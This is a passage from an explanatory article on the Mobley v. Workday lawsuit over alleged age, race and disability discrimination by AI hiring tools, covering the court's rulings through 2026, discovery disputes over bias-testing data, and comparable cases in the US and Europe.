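In July 2024 the judge let much of Mobley's second complaint proceed. She rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates (Akin Gump, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026). But she accepted that Workday could plausibly be an employer's agent, since Mobley had alleged that Workday's customers delegated the traditional task of advancing and rejecting candidates to its software. In law an agent is anyone who acts on another's behalf, and the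 discrimination statutes count an employer's agents as employers.

She illustrated the limit of this theory with a spreadsheet. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort people by age and refuses to interview the oldest, the spreadsheet's maker is not liable. By that reasoning, a vendor whose software merely applied a customer's "under 55" rule would probably not be liable as an agent, but a vendor whose model assesses candidates might be. Many hiring agents both apply the recruiter's requirements and score candidates themselves.

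The July ruling dismissed the intentional discrimination claims but let the disparate impact claims proceed. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Lin relied on the number of rejections, their timing, and the allegation that the software was trained on biased data. Some rejections had arrived outside business hours or within an hour of an application.

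That was enough at a stage when a judge must assume that the allegations are true, but it would be weak proof. The news outlet Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, reports figures that the plaintiffs took from a Workday witness: in 2024, employers received over 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software and made over 27 million offers, or about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. If every application had the same independent chance of an offer, about one in 2,700 people who sent 100 applications would receive none. With so many applicants, some would receive no offers even without any bias, and this would happen more often to people who apply for highly competitive jobs.

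### The collective action on age

On 16 May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to invite other people to join the age claim as a collective action. Each person must opt in, unlike in a class action, which normally includes everyone who fits its description unless they opt out.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". Three things must be true of an application:

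- Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened it.
- The result was not a recommendation to hire.
- The employer received that result, or Workday rejected the application automatically.

The order left the parties to settle what counts as a recommendation. One tool, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and rates the match as strong, good, fair or low. Lin thought a "low" rating could qualify as a denied recommendation, but did not decide whether anything short of "strong" would. Mobley only had to make substantial allegations that one policy affected the whole group. The order's immediate effect was that other applicants would hear about the case.

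Workday's main defence is that its customers' staff make the hiring decisions. It told Fortune (2025) that customers "maintain full control and human oversight of their hiring process". It also said that its AI looks only at qualifications and is not trained to use or identify race, age or disability. Excluding such traits, an approach known as fairness through unawareness, does not rule out an effect through proxies such as graduation year.

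Lin did not accept human involvement as a reason to stop the collective action. She wrote that even if the software could not reject anyone without some action by the employer, Mobley's theory was broader than automatic rejection, because he alleged that the software took part in the decision. The alleged injury was having to compete on unequal terms, so someone who would have been turned down anyway can still ask the court to stop the practice, although they may not be entitled to damages.

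This treats the software's step separately from the employer's, which leaves a problem for trial. If Workday's customers often ignore its scores, as the Danish recruiters often ignored their AI's list, many low ratings had no effect on the applicants.

Workday also argued that its customers differ too much for one case. They can switch the AI features on or off, and a tool that learns from an employer's existing staff would favour different people at different companies. Lin answered that the collective includes only people whose applications the AI had assessed. She added that in most large disparate-impact cases, some regions or divisions show a stronger effect than others, and plaintiffs can still use statistics to prove the overall effect of a common policy. Workday could later present evidence that its AI does not work uniformly.

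### Finding the applicants

In July 2025 Lin extended the collective to cover features from HiredScore, which Workday had bought in 2024. The parties then had to find people who did not know whether any AI had scored them.

Workday did not want to reveal its customers' names. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Tentative Ruling* (2025) therefore outlined a plan in which applicants would list every employer they had applied to through Workday since September 2020. An outside administrator would compare their answers with a confidential list of customers that had enabled AI features. Applicants with a match could opt in, and the parties would then ask the employers what the software had recommended. The plaintiffs would pay to advertise the case on social media, since the notice would not appear on Workday's platform.

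Lin approved a notice plan on 2 December 2025, and applicants had until 7 March 2026 to opt in to the collective. More than 15,000 people joined. Workday had warned that the collective could include "hundreds of millions" of people.

### The rulings of 2026

Workday next argued that the age statute's protection against disparate impact does not cover job applicants. Because Lin had already dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, winning this argument would have ended the age claim. The federal appeals courts for the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits have interpreted the statute the same way Workday does.

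On 6 March 2026 Lin ruled that applicants may bring such claims. HR Dive (2026) reports her reasoning. Workday cited failed attempts in Congress to add applicants to the statute, and Lin replied that the Supreme Court has rejected similar arguments. A 2017 decision from the same district had already allowed applicants' claims. Workday argued that this decision no longer held after the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, but Lin found that it had never depended on such deference. She also found the EEOC's long-standing view persuasive.

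The lawyer Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, describes the effect of the March order as "not much, carry on". That is fair for this court, which had reached the same conclusion nine years earlier. The disagreement between courts matters a lot for applicants elsewhere, because a trial court in Chicago or Atlanta must follow its own appeals court and reject the claim. Workday asked Lin to let it appeal the question to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above hers, before the case ended. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that she refused in July, but an appeal could still overturn her ruling later.

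The next order, of 22 June, concerned which claims could stay in the latest version of the complaint, which by then included sex discrimination. Maatman, Brown and Underwood cite the order page by page in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. Some reports overstated it. ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* reported that a judge had given the go-ahead for a class action, but the plaintiffs did not ask for class certification until September.

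Lin reportedly allowed the claims under California's employment discrimination statute to proceed because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designs and operates the tools from its headquarters in the state. Workday argued that it should be liable only if its customers were. Lin relied on *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks*, a 2023 California Supreme Court decision under which a company acting for an employer is directly liable for its own part in a regulated activity. Applicants from other states may therefore be able to use California law against vendors based in California.

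In June, Judge Lin ruled for Workday on two points. She removed a claim about discrimination against Asian Americans and a theory that Workday was liable as an employer because it uses the tools on its own applicants. She removed them because the plaintiffs had added both without permission, and she did not decide whether either had merit.

### The position in December 2026

The plaintiffs asked on 14 September for permission to bring class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and also asked Lin to break up the age collective, so that each person would have to sue alone. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes both filings. Lin will hear the motions on 9 March 2027.

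Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to judge job by job whether Workday acted as an agent. It also says that two different companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data. It maintains that for the great majority of the 15,000 people, there is no evidence that its AI scored them.

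The age claim looks particularly vulnerable. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the plaintiffs' data does not include it, and declined to give an opinion on what caused the rejections. A judge looks at evidence more closely at this stage than in May 2025, and Lin's notice plan put the burden on the plaintiffs to show that the AI features did not recommend the people in the collective. Lin has not ruled on Workday's description of the plaintiffs' evidence.

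Workday also points out that the plaintiffs' statements describe rejection or silence from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature, and the same from nearly 500 that had not. This argument is weaker. The comparison would be strong evidence if the feature were supposed to reject everyone. But if the feature cut older people's chance of an offer by a fifth, from 7.6% to 6.1%, they would receive about seven offers from 112 applications instead of eight or nine. Luck could easily produce or hide that difference, so a few people's experiences cannot establish or exclude an effect of that size.

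### Cases beyond Workday

The law firm Dickinson Wright (2025) mentions claims against Intuit and HireVue, whose interview technology, according to the American Civil Liberties Union, disadvantages disabled and minority applicants. The dispute began when a deaf Indigenous woman who had sought a promotion at Intuit complained to civil rights agencies, so it concerns origin as well as disability.

In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, whose rulings are not binding, found that Meta had discriminated by sex in how Facebook's algorithm distributed job advertisements. Like Mobley's case, this one was brought against the company that ran the algorithm instead of the employers who used it. The people affected had never applied because they had not seen the advertisements.

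An older European case involved age, sex and origin together, though no algorithm. Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer in her forties, applied twice to a German company for a software job that matched her qualifications. It rejected her both times without an interview or a reason. In *Meister* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that she had no right to learn whether the company had hired someone else, but that a national court could treat a refusal to give any information as one sign of discrimination. Under EU law, once an applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none. An employer in Lyon that refused to explain why an agent rejected the woman from Kraków would therefore risk having a court count that refusal against it.

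### Why these claims are hard to prove

A US applicant starts with less information. In the Workday case, Mobley could see only that employers had rejected him and when. He could not see a score, the scores of younger applicants, or whether anyone had opened his application. Several organisations hold the evidence, and the case has shown how hard it is to bring together.

| Evidence | Who holds it | Position in the Workday case |
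| --- | --- | --- |
| Which employers enabled the AI features | Workday | Workday had to list them for the outside administrator |
| An applicant's score | Workday's systems, on behalf of the employer | Workday can identify it if the employer consents |
| An applicant's age | The employer, if it collected it | Missing from the data obtained, according to Workday |
| Other applications | The employer | The plaintiffs have sent demands to some employers |
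| Workday's own tests for bias | Workday | Protected from disclosure |

On 29 May 2026, magistrate judge Laurel Beeler ruled on what Workday had to hand over. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that she let Workday keep its bias-testing data secret under attorney-client privilege, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday had published a fact sheet saying that it tests for bias, but mentioning the tests did not waive the privilege.

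A month later Workday told HR Dive that it tests its products rigorously "to confirm our tools do not harm protected groups". That may be true, but neither the plaintiffs nor the public can check the test results. To rely on them in court, as California's regulations allow, Workday would probably have to disclose them.

Beeler also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data. Workday's contracts allow it to release such data under a court order, and in May 2025 Lin had expected that clause to help identify people for the collective. Beeler held that the clause did not give Workday legal control of the data, since the company cannot demand it from customers at will. Some customers had meanwhile told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for the data, and Beeler encouraged everyone to cooperate.

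She did order Workday to produce reports on its own workforce, because it uses the same tools in its own hiring. These may help with race and sex, but the standard federal workforce report does not record age. Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation years could identify who was over 40, though Mobley fears the software used that same proxy against him.

An applicant has to choose whom to sue before knowing whether the employer's settings or the vendor's score caused the rejection. If one company rejects older applicants because its recruiter set an unnecessary requirement, the spreadsheet example suggests that only the employer is liable. If the vendor's score caused the rejections, both may be liable.

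Statistics for the whole group can also mislead. If Workday's features behave like the pymetrics models, a nationwide average could hide harm at some employers. But separate claims for each job would be small and expensive, so few rejected applicants would bring them. The EEOC supported Mobley in 2024, but applicants can expect little help from it now that it has changed its policy on disparate impact.

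### What discovery could reveal

Discovery, when each side must hand over relevant evidence, could still produce information that researchers have not been able to get. New York's audits and the pymetrics and Jobindex studies each covered only part of the hiring process. Employers' records could connect those parts for each applicant, showing the score, whether a recruiter opened the application and for how long, and whether that person got the job.

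They could also allow a comparison of the same employer before and after it enabled an AI feature, which is better than comparing different employers. Suppose a company invited 10% of younger applicants and 9% of older ones before enabling the feature, an impact ratio of 0.9. Afterwards it invited 10% and 6%, a ratio of 0.6, while similar companies without the feature stayed at 0.9. That would be good evidence that the feature, or the way recruiters used it, had changed the result. If the ratio stayed at 0.9 even though the scores favoured younger people, recruiters were probably correcting or ignoring the scores. The analyst would still have to check that the company had not begun advertising different jobs at the same time.

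The public might see little of this even if the plaintiffs obtain it. Courts often keep applicants' and companies' data confidential, and a settlement can end a case before the evidence comes out. iTutorGroup settled before the parties began discovery about the applicants its software had rejected.
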